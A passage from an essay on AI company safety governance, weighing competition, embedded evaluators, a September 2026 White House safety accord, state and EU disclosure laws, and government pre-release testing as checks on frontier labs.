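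Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The spread of scaling policies after 2023 supports this. The softer goals that replaced some of Anthropic's commitments have also produced results. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological safeguards in October 2026, nearly three months early. But that goal cost little in lost sales, while a pause can cost a great deal, and companies are less likely to copy expensive practices.

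### What the remedies would change

Embedded evaluators change who sees the evidence. If one had worked at OpenAI in early 2026, the two employees could have taken their warning to someone whose job did not depend on the release date. An evaluator could also report that a company had shortened a test or rewritten a rule. But the executives could still have gone ahead with the release, and a company that controls access can narrow the evaluator's work partway through, as METR found at Anthropic. Anthropic's policy sets useful conditions for outside reviewers of its risk reports. They must have no financial stake in the company, and their income should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar firms.

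The White House accord of 29 September 2026 tries to change how companies supervise themselves. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it with OpenAI's president and President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

1. controls that monitor models during training and use;
2. an internal team that checks the controls;
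3. an independent outside auditor;
4. an independent committee of the board, which receives the others' reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The board committee is the most useful addition because warnings would no longer reach only the executives responsible for the launch. But the accord is voluntary, sets no minimum time for tests and specifies no result that would stop a training run. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start". Directors also answer to shareholders, so a committee may face the same pressure as the managers it supervises.

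Legal duties can remove Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its promise, but only if they bind its rivals too. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. These laws make it harder to withhold information, but they do less about the contents of the plans, which the companies still write. At ITER, by contrast, the French regulator decides what the operators may do in each phase, and they cannot change the neutron limit when it becomes inconvenient. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic, by its own logic, should push harder for regulation. Amodei's proposed law is a step in that direction.

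Publicly funded testers don't depend on AI companies for business, and they can compare results across laboratories. The newsletter Superintelligence reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate their models before release, and that Microsoft has a similar agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute. But tests before release come too late to stop a company from using a model internally, and governments may have their own reasons to want fast progress.

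They can also keep the results confidential, as DARPA does with its findings on quantum computers. In June 2026 an executive order led to a voluntary federal process for reviewing frontier models, and the government kept the review framework confidential. In September, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it. Unless the government does so, outsiders cannot tell which results would count against a model, or whether officials have relaxed the standard to let a company meet its launch date.
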